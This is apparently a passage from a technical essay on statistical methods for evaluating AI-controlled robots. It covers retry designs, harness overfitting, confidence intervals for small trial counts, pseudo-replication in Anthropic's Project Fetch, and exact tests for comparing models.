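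A team that wants to make a claim about retries should run them in the same scene rather than calculate the result from single attempts, because repeated attempts in one scene may not be independent. If a robot always succeeds in 30% of rooms and always fails in the rest, its overall success rate is 30%, and so are its chances of succeeding at least once in three attempts in the same room and of succeeding all three times.

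A model may also improve over several attempts through luck rather than learning. *VRL-Bench* separates the two on computer tasks. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) allowed every method at most six attempts per task, with the first attempt shared by all methods. If the first attempt failed, some methods gave the model notes based on the failure, while the comparison method, memory-free retry, started again without notes.

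Notes helped in some cases and did harm in others. On a simulated shopping site, a method called Reflexion, in which the model writes about what went wrong, raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate within six attempts from 39% to 55%. Another method, which keeps a running cheat sheet, lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's success rate on the same site from 50% to 39%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Notes can commit a model to a wrong explanation of its failure when starting fresh would have led it to try something else.

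In another experiment, Bai and colleagues gave an older model up to five attempts at each of 100 questions. It answered 36% correctly on the first attempt. With more attempts, it reached 49% with its notes and 50% without them, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned from its notes.

Robotics teams can copy this design. After a failed first trial, they would reset the room and give the model two more trials in random order, one with a record of the failure and one without. This comparison would strengthen Berman and colleagues' evidence that newer Claude models learn from earlier attempts. They report the average first attempt and the average best attempt, but the best of several attempts will usually be better than the first even if the model learns nothing. The newer models did gain more than the older ones, which is some evidence of learning.

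### Helping too much

A team can also overestimate a model by adjusting the harness until it suits the test. Suppose a team tries five harnesses 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The best of the five will score about 63% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by about 13 percentage points, even if the team acted honestly.

The remedy is to develop the harness on some tasks and reserve others for the final test. Pan and colleagues split each type of game into ten tasks for finding mistakes, ten for choosing between versions and ten for the final test. They had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures and write instructions for Jev. After one round, Jev's average score rose by 10.9 points on the tasks used to choose between versions, but by only 5.8 points on the reserved tasks.

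Wu and colleagues developed their harness on 20 tasks from the RoboLab-120 benchmark, where the model's success rate was 96.7%. They then reported 83.3% on all 120 tasks. If the model did as well on the original 20 as before, its success rate on the other 100 was about 81%. The original 20 may have been easier, or the harness may have been fitted too closely to them. The 81% is the better estimate for new tasks, and it is still far above the previous best result of 57.1% on the full benchmark.

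A comparison can also mislead if the team puts more work into one model than another. Berman and colleagues avoided this by using the same prompt template for every model on each interface. But a shared prompt may still happen to suit one model better than the others, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 12 points. A team can instead spend the same number of hours tuning each model on the development tasks and report how it spent them.

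Some unequal treatment is hard to see. Berman and colleagues found that one company hosting OpenAI's models silently limited requests to 50 images, so they excluded that company. They also avoided hosts that ran lower-precision versions of Kimi K2.6. Otherwise, a difference between hosting services could have looked like a difference between models.

### When elicitation has been sufficient

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the claim. If the claim is that a system can do a task, the team can stop after one clean, unaided success on a reserved task. If the claim is about a product, the team should put in as much effort as the product's users will. A claim that a system can't do a task requires the most work, because someone else may find a prompt or tool that the team missed.

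For a claim of inability, elicitation is sufficient when the team has fixed every obvious fault and has then tried at least one serious change to each of these:

- what the model sees and knows about the robot
- how it commands the robot
- how long it may reason and how many actions it may take
- how much practice, and if possible further training, it receives

The team freezes the harness only when none of the latest changes has raised success on the development tasks by more than a threshold it set beforehand. It then runs the reserved tasks once.

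The variety of changes tried matters more than the number. Wu and colleagues added a separate planning step and written reminders, but neither helped. If they had stopped there, they would have settled for a score of 65%, but sharper images then raised it to 83.3%.

The team must also run enough development trials to detect an improvement. If a change raises the success rate from zero to 10%, the team will see no successes about 12% of the time with 20 trials and about 4% of the time with 30. If the budget allows, a second team should then spend a fixed number of days trying to beat the result on the development tasks. The report should list every change that either team tried.

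## Working out what a few trials say about one success rate

With its harness frozen, a team might run five trials and count three successes, as Claude Opus 4.1 had on the Plan task. That is 60%, but the true success rate could be much lower or higher. Statisticians have long had methods for calculating the range of plausible rates, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies them to robots.

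### The binomial model

Suppose a robot succeeds with the same probability *p* on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of three successes followed by two failures is then *p* × *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). Three successes can fall among five trials in ten different orders, so the chance of exactly three is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)². For *k* successes in *n* trials, the chance is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

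where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. A robot with a 50% success rate gets exactly three out of five about 31% of the time. With a rate of 30% the figure is 13%, and with 90% it is 7%. Three out of five would therefore not be very surprising from a poor system or a good one.

The model assumes that the team fixed the number of trials beforehand, every trial either passes or fails, the success rate stays constant, and the trials are independent. Independence is often doubtful when the trials share a room. Vincent and colleagues point out that a sunset can break these assumptions by changing the lighting between trials.

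### Three ways to calculate an interval

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval comes from the binomial formula. Its lower end is the success rate at which the observed result or a better one would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed result or a worse one would have a 2.5% chance. For three successes in five trials, these rates are 15% and 95%.

The Wilson interval uses a bell curve to approximate the binomial, but calculates the curve's width separately for each candidate success rate. Its two ends are

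(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The effect is roughly to add two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%. Three out of five gives 23% to 88%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each success rate was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Under Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. For three successes in five trials, the interval is 22% to 88%.

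Unlike the two confidence intervals, the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the success rate, given the prior.

| Trials | Successes | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0–71% | 0–56% | 1–60% |
| 3 | 2 | 9–99% | 21–94% | 19–93% |
| 3 | 3 | 29–100% | 44–100% | 40–99% |
| 5 | 0 | 0–52% | 0–43% | 0–46% |
| 5 | 3 | 15–95% | 23–88% | 22–88% |
| 5 | 5 | 48–100% | 57–100% | 54–100% |
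| 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 0–28% | 0–28% |
| 10 | 5 | 19–81% | 24–76% | 23–77% |
| 10 | 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 0 | 0–17% | 0–16% | 0–16% |
| 20 | 10 | 27–73% | 30–70% | 30–70% |
| 20 | 20 | 83–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 0 | 0–7% | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| 50 | 25 | 36–64% | 37–63% | 37–63% |
| 50 | 50 | 93–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |

The choice of method matters a lot with three or five trials but hardly at all with 50. The exact interval is the widest because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, so it is a sensible choice when a false claim would do serious harm. The other two usually come closer to 95% on average but can fall below it for particular rates.

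### Why the usual formula fails

Many reports use a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few trials, the formula can give absurd answers. Three successes in five trials give a range of 17% to 103%, and zero in five gives exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

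Suppose the true success rate is 10% and a team runs five trials. The usual formula's "95%" interval contains 10% in only 40% of such experiments, mainly because the robot fails every trial in 59% of them, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at 0%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain 10% in 92% of experiments, and the exact interval does so in 99%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 results. Even with 100 results, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did badly with small samples. If all five trials fail, for example, every resample also consists of five failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.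 In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had similarly recommended Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior.

The usual formula is still common in robotics. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a ten-trial result near 90% at about 19 points either way, which would take the upper end to 109%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) instead prints a table of Wilson intervals for every possible result of ten trials, where nine successes give 60% to 98%. The same table applies to every task and model tested with ten trials.

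### When every trial fails

If a model fails all *n* trials, the only question is how high its success rate could still be. A one-sided 95% limit answers this by putting the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all five trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 45%. The two-sided 95% interval goes up to 52% because it allows only a 2.5% risk at each end. All six Butter-Bench models failed all five Absence trials, but each model's results, taken alone, are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

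The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. With 30 trials the rule gives 10%, close to the correct 9.5%, but with five it gives 60% instead of 45%.

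A team can use the same equation to work out how many trials it needs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses it to plan small medical trials. For example, if seven patients take a cancer drug with a protective treatment and none lose their hearing, the result rules out a hearing-loss rate of 31% at 90% confidence. The table gives the number of robot trials needed at one-sided 95% confidence, and how many more are needed if the plan allows for one success.

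| Success rate to exclude | Trials needed if all fail | Trials needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A team has to choose its column in advance, because extending the test after an unexpected success would invalidate the 95%.

Bayesian results are especially sensitive to the prior when there are no successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians consider neutral. After no successes in ten trials, the one-sided upper limit on the success rate was 24% with Beta(1, 1), but priors that put more weight near 0 and 100% could make it arbitrarily close to zero.

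Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer priors based on real knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new dye used in medical imaging. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate, while a prior based on the known risk of the old dye gives 0.11%. Using the old dye's risk is reasonable because the two dyes are similar. Doing the same with AI models is riskier, because a prior based on last year's models could make a new model look incapable when its own trials don't justify that.

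A cautious limit on a success rate can be far from the best estimate. After five failures in five trials, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a 14% chance of success on the next trial, far below the 45% upper limit. Someone planning safeguards may reasonably use the higher figure, but someone deciding whether to buy the robot should not expect it to succeed 45% of the time.

### Reading single results from Butter-Bench

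The exact interval for Claude Opus 4.1 on Plan, 15% to 95%, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the robot merely drifted around the corner. The three models that passed all five Search trials could still have true success rates as low as 48%. The best result on Wait, one success in five trials, is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1% to 72%.

Grok 4 chose the right package in four of five Infer trials, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 28% to 99% for its success rate. That interval includes 33%, the rate expected from picking one of the three packages at random, so it doesn't rule out guessing. A one-sided 95% limit puts the lowest plausible rate at 34%, just high enough to rule out guessing. Someone who chose between the two methods after seeing the result could reach either conclusion. One or two more trials, if the team had planned them in advance, would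 have been more useful than debating which limit to use.

### Lower bounds for robot policies

A buyer often needs to know the lowest success rate consistent with the trials. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials in a new scene with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 in a different new scene without one. They calculated 95% lower bounds of 3.5% and 64.1%, so a buyer who needed a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the second scene but not the first.

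Their method refines the exact interval, which has to be slightly too wide because successes come in whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the coverage exactly 95%. The ordinary exact bounds for the same results would be about 2.8% and 64.0%. The refined bounds are slightly tighter, but two teams with identical results could report different ones, so the ordinary bounds are probably better for publication.

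For planning, Vincent and colleagues' measure of tightness is more useful. It is the average amount by which the lower bound falls below the true rate. With 50 trials and 95% confidence, this shortfall is at most about 12 percentage points, whatever the true rate. A team can choose any two of the confidence, the tightness and the number of trials, and calculate the third. Vincent and colleagues checked the method on five simulated tasks, calculating 100 bounds per task, each from 40 trials. The bounds were correct 90% to 97% of the time, about as often as they should be.

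### The trial counts in "Claude plays robotics"

Berman and colleagues chose different numbers of trials for different experiments. The last two columns below apply the binomial model to those numbers. They are relevant only to experiments where each trial either passed or failed, and many measured something else, such as how long a robot kept its balance.

| Trials per model and setting | Main use | Highest rate left open if all fail (one-sided) | Margin near 50% |
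|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Simple control tasks, balancing and standing | 8% | ±16 points |
| 36 | Three new arm tasks | 8% | ±16 points |
| 50 | Visual aids for the arm | 6% | ±13 points |
| 100 | Navigation | 3% | ±10 points |
| 200 | The 40 LIBERO arm tasks | 1.5% | ±7 points |

They considered 35 trials enough to compare broad trends within their computing budget. That seems right, but 35 trials are too few to show that something never happens. No model got the humanoid to stand up, yet 35 failures by one model through one interface would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 8%.

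Running 200 arm trials was worthwhile because successes were so rare. Under direct control, the best model succeeded in 11 trials, or 5.5%, which gives an interval of about 3% to 10%. A model with a 5.5% success rate would fail five trials in a row 75% of the time, and 35 in a row 14% of the time. However, the 200 trials were five runs of each of 40 tasks, so they may give less information than 200 independent trials.

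### What graded scores add

Pass-or-fail scoring loses a lot of information, because a robot that completes nine tenths of a task scores zero, the same as one that never moves. A graded score gives credit for progress. For example, *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) scores a robot making iced tea in steps of one sixth, and counts a trial as a success only if the robot gets full marks.

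Graded scores also vary less from trial to trial, because scores between 0 and 1 with a given average vary most when every score is exactly 0 or 1. If a robot is equally likely to score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, its average is 0.5, and a team can estimate that average from 56 trials as precisely as it could estimate a 50% success rate from 100.

The saving can be much larger when a team wants to know which of two systems is better. *Beyond Binary Success* reanalysed tests in which robots had received partial credit under rules written beforehand. On a simulated fruit-sorting task, graded scores separated two policies after 18 trials of each, while pass-or-fail scores took 77. The saving was smaller across five tasks on real robots, where graded scores needed about 25% to 30% fewer trials than the best pass-or-fail method. On one task, neither kind of score separated the policies within 50 trials.

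A drawback of partial credit is that an average score of 50% doesn't show how often the robot finishes. It could finish half its trials and never start the others, or get halfway every time. The average also depends on the partly arbitrary choice of how much credit each step earns. In Berman and colleagues' tests of direct arm control, Claude Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks. A score that gave generous credit for touching and grasping could have wrongly ranked Opus 4.6 higher.

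*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, reports both a success rate and a graded score. The graded score gives partial credit but reaches 100 only when the whole task succeeds. Teams should report both measures and base any claim about completing the task on the success rate alone.

The binomial intervals don't work for graded scores, but Vincent and colleagues describe a method that does. It sets an upper limit on the share of trials that will fall at or below each possible score, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The simplest version adds √(3/(2*n*)) to each observed share, which is about 27 points for 20 trials. If 8 of 20 trials got no more than halfway, then at 95% confidence no more than 67% would do so in the long run. A binomial limit would be six points lower, at 61%, because it would only have to hold for that one score rather than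 for every score at once.

### Choosing the number of trials

Teams often choose a number by custom. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* complains that even the careful team that runs 50 hardware trials per condition set that number "by fiat rather than derivation". A team can derive the number from its claim instead:

1. Decide which success rate would matter. A rate of 5% may worry someone assessing misuse, while an office manager may need 90%.
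2. To show that a system can do a task, choose the lowest success rate worth detecting and use the "all fail" column above. If the true rate is 10%, 29 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.
3. To show that success is rare, use the same column, or the next one if the claim should survive a single success.
4. To show that a system is reliable, swap successes and failures. Claiming a success rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row, or 45 out of 46. Then check that a good system would probably pass. One with a true rate of 95% would get 29 in a row only 23% of the time, so the test would usually reject a system that deserved to pass.
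5. To estimate a success rate near 50%, choose a margin. About 21 trials give ±20 points, 93 give ±10 and 381 give ±5. *RoboLab* similarly recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks.
6. Before starting, calculate the interval for every result that seems likely. If they would all leave the claim undecided, run more trials, make a weaker claim or test fewer tasks. Butter-Bench gave each model 30 trials across six tasks. Thirty trials on Absence alone, if all had failed, would have excluded a success rate of 10%, but the test would then have covered only one part of the errand.

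## Counting independent observations

Butter-Bench tested each model in 30 trials, with five attempts at each of six tasks. All the trials used one office, one kind of robot and one set of instructions. A binomial interval assumes 30 independent trials, but trials that share this much can contain far less information.

The shirt-folding tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. They ran two systems 25 times each, five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both systems always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Anyone who knew the starting arrangement could have predicted most of the results. A system's 25 trials therefore provide little more evidence of how it would perform from new arrangements than five independent trials would.

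An independent unit is the smallest thing a team samples or assigns separately, such as a task, a starting arrangement, a room or a group of people. Repeated measurements within a unit give more information about that unit, but they don't increase the number of independent units.

### Variation between tasks and within them

Suppose a robot would pass 10% of its trials on half of the tasks a team might choose (the hard ones) and 70% on the other half (the easy ones), for an average of 40%. If the team picks six tasks at random, there is a 22% chance that at least five will be hard or at least five will be easy. With five hard tasks and one easy one, the robot would score about 20%, however many times the team repeated them.

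The average score therefore depends both on which tasks the team picked and on how the robot happened to do in each attempt. For *T* tasks run *R* times each, the variance of the average score is

between-task variance/*T* + within-task variance/(*T* × *R*)

The between-task variance measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task. Here every task's rate is 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-task variance measures how much results differ between attempts at the same task. For a success rate *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the hard tasks and 0.21 for the easy ones, or 0.15 on average. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed average and the true one.

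With 30 trials, the team could choose either of these designs:

- Six tasks run five times each: 0.09/6 + 0.15/30 = 0.020, a standard error of about 14 percentage points.
- Thirty tasks run once each: 0.09/30 + 0.15/30 = 0.008, a standard error of about 9 points.

The six-task design is only as precise as 12 trials on 12 different tasks. Repeating the same six tasks any number of times would not bring the standard error below about 12 points.

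The between-task term drops out if the claim is only about the tasks the team tested. For example, if a factory needs a robot for six particular jobs, the robot's performance on other jobs doesn't matter, and 30 trials on those six jobs give a standard error of about 7 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Butter-Bench look much like this example. It passed 5, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 2 of its five trials on the six tasks, so the between-task variance is about 0.08 and the within-task variance about 0.18. The standard error of its 40% score is therefore about 8 percentage points for those six tasks and 14 for new tasks of the same kind. Six tasks are too few to estimate the variance well, so the 95% interval for new tasks is very wide, from about 5% to 75%. Treating all 30 trials as independent gives a Wilson interval of 25% to 58%, which is too narrow for new tasks and slightly too wide for the original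 six.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derived the same variance formula for tests of language models in *Beyond the Singular*. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured its two parts in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and twice as wide as necessary for the original 99. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run, because about 80% of the problems gave the same result all five times.

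New tasks take time to build, so running as many different tasks as possible isn't always the best use of a budget. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as

√(within-task variance/between-task variance × cost of a new task/cost of one run)

With the variances from the example, a team should run each task about four times if a new task takes ten times the resources of a trial, and once if it takes the same. Running some tasks two or three times is still worthwhile, because the team can't separate the two kinds of variance using only single runs.

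### How much agents vary between runs

Repeating a run is probably more useful for agents than for the programming problems above, because an agent takes many steps and an early difference can change the later ones. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 tests without changing anything. The agent passed 15 tests every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

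Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word fragment, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely fragment, rounding and the way servers group requests can change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. Variation remained at temperature zero. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different plans. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

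A robot adds physical variation. If the gripper lands two millimetres further left, the next picture is different and the model may choose a different move. A team therefore can't treat one run from a fixed starting position as definitive.

The scorer can also be inconsistent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this spread came from an AI judge that wrote new scoring criteria for each run. A robotics team that uses an AI judge should settle on one set of criteria beforehand and score some recordings twice to see how often the verdict changes.

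### Run-to-run variation in the Embodied Agent Arena

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases that range from estimating distances in a photograph to controlling a simulated robot arm. They ran most perception cases five times per model, but three times for Claude Fable 5.1.

On 220 questions about spatial relations, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.5%, but its standard deviation was 5.1 points. If its answers within each run had been independent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 3.2 points. Something may have affected whole runs at once, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

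Claude Fable 5.1's results on 23 questions about videos are a much clearer case. Its average score was 36.2%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across three runs, but chance could explain a standard deviation of only about 10 points. Over those runs, Fable gave no valid answer to 74 of its 660 spatial questions, and these counted as failures. One run with many missing answers could explain the spread. Huang and colleagues also mention that the tools could be set up differently from run to run. Either way, a run's 23 answers were not 23 independent observations of Fable's spatial reasoning.

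Errors can also repeat across runs. When asked whether something was to a person's left or right, the smallest Qwen model got the same six of seven questions wrong in all five runs. Those 30 wrong answers come from only six questions, so they are strong evidence that the model gets those six wrong but much weaker evidence about its ability to tell left from right in general.

In the results closest to robot control, the models attempted each of 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The manipulation tasks came from 13 existing benchmarks, and tasks from the same benchmark often share a simulator, a robot and an interface. Opus 5.5 scored 0% on two of the benchmarks and 100% on two others. Its average across all 182 tasks is 47.8%, with a standard error of about 4 points if the tasks are independent. If we instead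 treat the 13 benchmarks as the independent units and weight them equally, its average is 44.5%, with a standard error of about 10 points.

The weighting also changes which model comes first. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon 47.8% to 44.0% when every task counted equally, but trailed 44.5% to 47.4% when every benchmark counted equally. Fifty of the tasks came from one benchmark on which Opus did particularly well.

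### Project Fetch, phase one

In August 2025, Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Fetch to see how much Claude helped people program a robot dog. It randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to make its robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program of its own, and finally without a person steering.

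Ilie and colleagues report that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information they found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Once connected to the camera, this team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, though its program showed only occasional still pictures instead of live video.

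By the end of the day, the team with Claude could get its robot to find the ball, walk to it and move it, but not to bring it back.

Several accidents affected a whole team at once. The team with Claude happened to get the only standalone hand controller, while the other team had to download a phone app. This probably explains why the team with Claude was faster on the first part, when nobody was using Claude. The same team happened to get a green ball, and the software it trained to recognise green balls at first failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass. This team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

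The controller helped the team with Claude, the green ball hurt it, and the hint probably narrowed its lead. Such accidents would tend to average out over many teams, but not over more tasks with the same two teams, because one early mistake can delay everything a team does later.

### Project Fetch, phase two

In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working without a human team. A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. The model had three trials.

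Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams completed. This was about 19 times faster than the team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without it. Its times were fairly consistent, except for one ball-detection trial that took much longer, probably because the model chose an outdated detection method.

Opus 4.7 still failed to retrieve the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball by itself, so the task was possible. Three failures in three trials would be consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, even for this exact set-up.

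### Pseudo-replication

Ilie and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the human teams' speech and found that the team without Claude used more negative words (p = 0.0017). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. This one is too small to have come from an analysis that treated the eight people as the independent units.

There are 70 ways to divide eight people into a team of four with Claude and a team of four without. In the most extreme result, every member of one team is more negative than every member of the other. Two of the 70 divisions give this result, one in each direction, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.029. Ilie and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and approximated the p-value with a bell curve. With no tied scores, this approximation can't go below about 0.021.

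The unit was probably some shorter stretch of the transcripts, though the paper's footnote doesn't specify it. Without ties, the test needs at least 14 observations to reach 0.0017. For example, seven stretches per team would give that value if all seven from one team were more negative than all seven from the other.

Counting stretches of one conversation as independent is pseudo-replication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same unit as separate units. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an almost identical case with mice. If four mice in one cage receive drug A and four in another cage receive drug B, the sample size is two cages, not eight mice, because anything else that differs between the cages could explain the result.

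Teammates in Project Fetch heard each other's complaints and shared setbacks. The near-collision alone could have made one team's conversation more negative. Even the lower limit of 0.029 is therefore too optimistic, because it was calculated as if teammates were independent.

With only one team per condition, no statistical test can separate the effect of Claude from the effect of the team. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (*Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, 2023) made the same objection to a medical trial that gave a treatment to 41 patients at one hospital and compared them with 41 at another. Recruiting more patients at the same two hospitals would not have fixed the problem.

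If each team counts as one observation, an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.33 with two teams per side, 0.10 with three, or 0.029 with four. This agrees with *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, which describes statistical comparison as uninformative with fewer than four groups per side. A larger Project Fetch would therefore need at least eight teams. Eight teams of two would require only 16 people, although pairs might work differently from groups of four.

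Some of Project Fetch's findings are convincing without a statistical test, either because the difference is very large or because one success is enough. To match Opus 4.7, the team with Claude would have had to cut three hours of work to less than ten minutes. It's hard to believe that four different non-experts would have made that much difference. The experiment also showed that non-experts with Claude can get a robot to find a ball and walk to it by itself within a day, since one team did so.

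The twofold difference between the human teams is much less secure. The team without Claude lost a lot of time to one bad decision that another unassisted team might not have made. Claude's help with connecting to the robot plausibly explains the gap, but two teams are too few to estimate the average benefit. The difference in negative emotion is even less secure, because of the near-collision and because the participants normally used Claude every day.

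The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code. That difference is probably real, because Claude could write code for each team member in parallel. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since Opus 4.7 later did better with about a tenth as much.

### Spreading trials across conditions

A team can get more information from the same number of trials by changing which conditions the trials share. If it tests one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in sunlight, a worn gripper or a tired operator could look like a difference between the models. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, avoids this by interleaving the systems. The operator sets up one starting position, runs every system from it in random order without knowing which is which, and then moves to the next position. This way, any gradual change affects all the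 systems about equally.

In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from practice, the systems run under anonymous labels that change at every starting position. If the labels stayed the same, an operator might notice that "system B" was clumsy and start to judge it differently. The researchers learn which system was which only after the session.

Random order is also useful when a team tests one model on several tasks. If the hardest task always comes last, its low score might be due to a warm motor or a low battery. The team should generate the order by computer and keep the random seed so that others can reproduce it. Reynolds warns that researchers often mislabel an alternating order as random.

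To estimate how well one system handles a task in general, the team should draw a new starting position for each trial. To compare systems, it should run each one from the same set of positions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest marking the positions in the scene or overlaying a saved image on the camera view, so that the operator can restore them accurately.

Testing in a second room can reveal problems that more trials in the first room would not. If a model passes 8 of 15 trials in one room and 1 of 15 in another, the room probably matters, and the pooled success rate of 30% describes neither room well. Similar results in both would be reassuring, but two rooms are too few to show how much results vary between rooms in general. *RoboArena* (2025) replaces the standard test room with blind comparisons of pairs of systems in many scenes at several institutions.

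The team should also try a second robot of the same model and run both robots in both rooms. If the second robot ran only in the second room, the team couldn't separate the effect of the robot from that of the room. Thirty-two trials would allow eight for each of the four combinations, with every trial starting from a new position and the order randomised over several days.

Interleaving language models takes little effort, because they usually run on remote servers and the operator only has to change a setting. Moving to another room takes more work, especially if the robot has to map it first. A team with only one room can still do a useful experiment if it limits its claim to that room. Whether they use one room or several, teams should publish the task, room, robot, date, starting position and result of every trial, so that readers can group the trials by the unit that matters for their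 question.

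## Comparing models with each other and with people

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Butter-Bench with 12 successes in 30 trials, and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11. The order might well reverse if both ran again. Chance affects both scores in a comparison, so telling two systems apart usually takes more trials than estimating the success rate of one.

### Exact tests for two success rates

On the Plan task, Claude Opus 4.1 passed three of five trials and GPT-5 passed none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the two models are equally good and the total of three successes is fixed. Three successes can fall among ten trials in 120 ways, and Claude gets all three in 10 of them, a probability of 8.3%. The same gap in GPT-5's favour would be equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.17.

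Barnard's test doesn't treat the total number of successes as fixed. It assumes that both models have the same success rate and calculates how often a gap at least as extreme would arise. It repeats this for every possible rate, and the highest probability it finds is the p-value. For three successes against none, the p-value is 0.06, which occurs at a shared rate of about 38%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) describes Barnard's test as a powerful choice when the number of trials is fixed. Either test is legitimate if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

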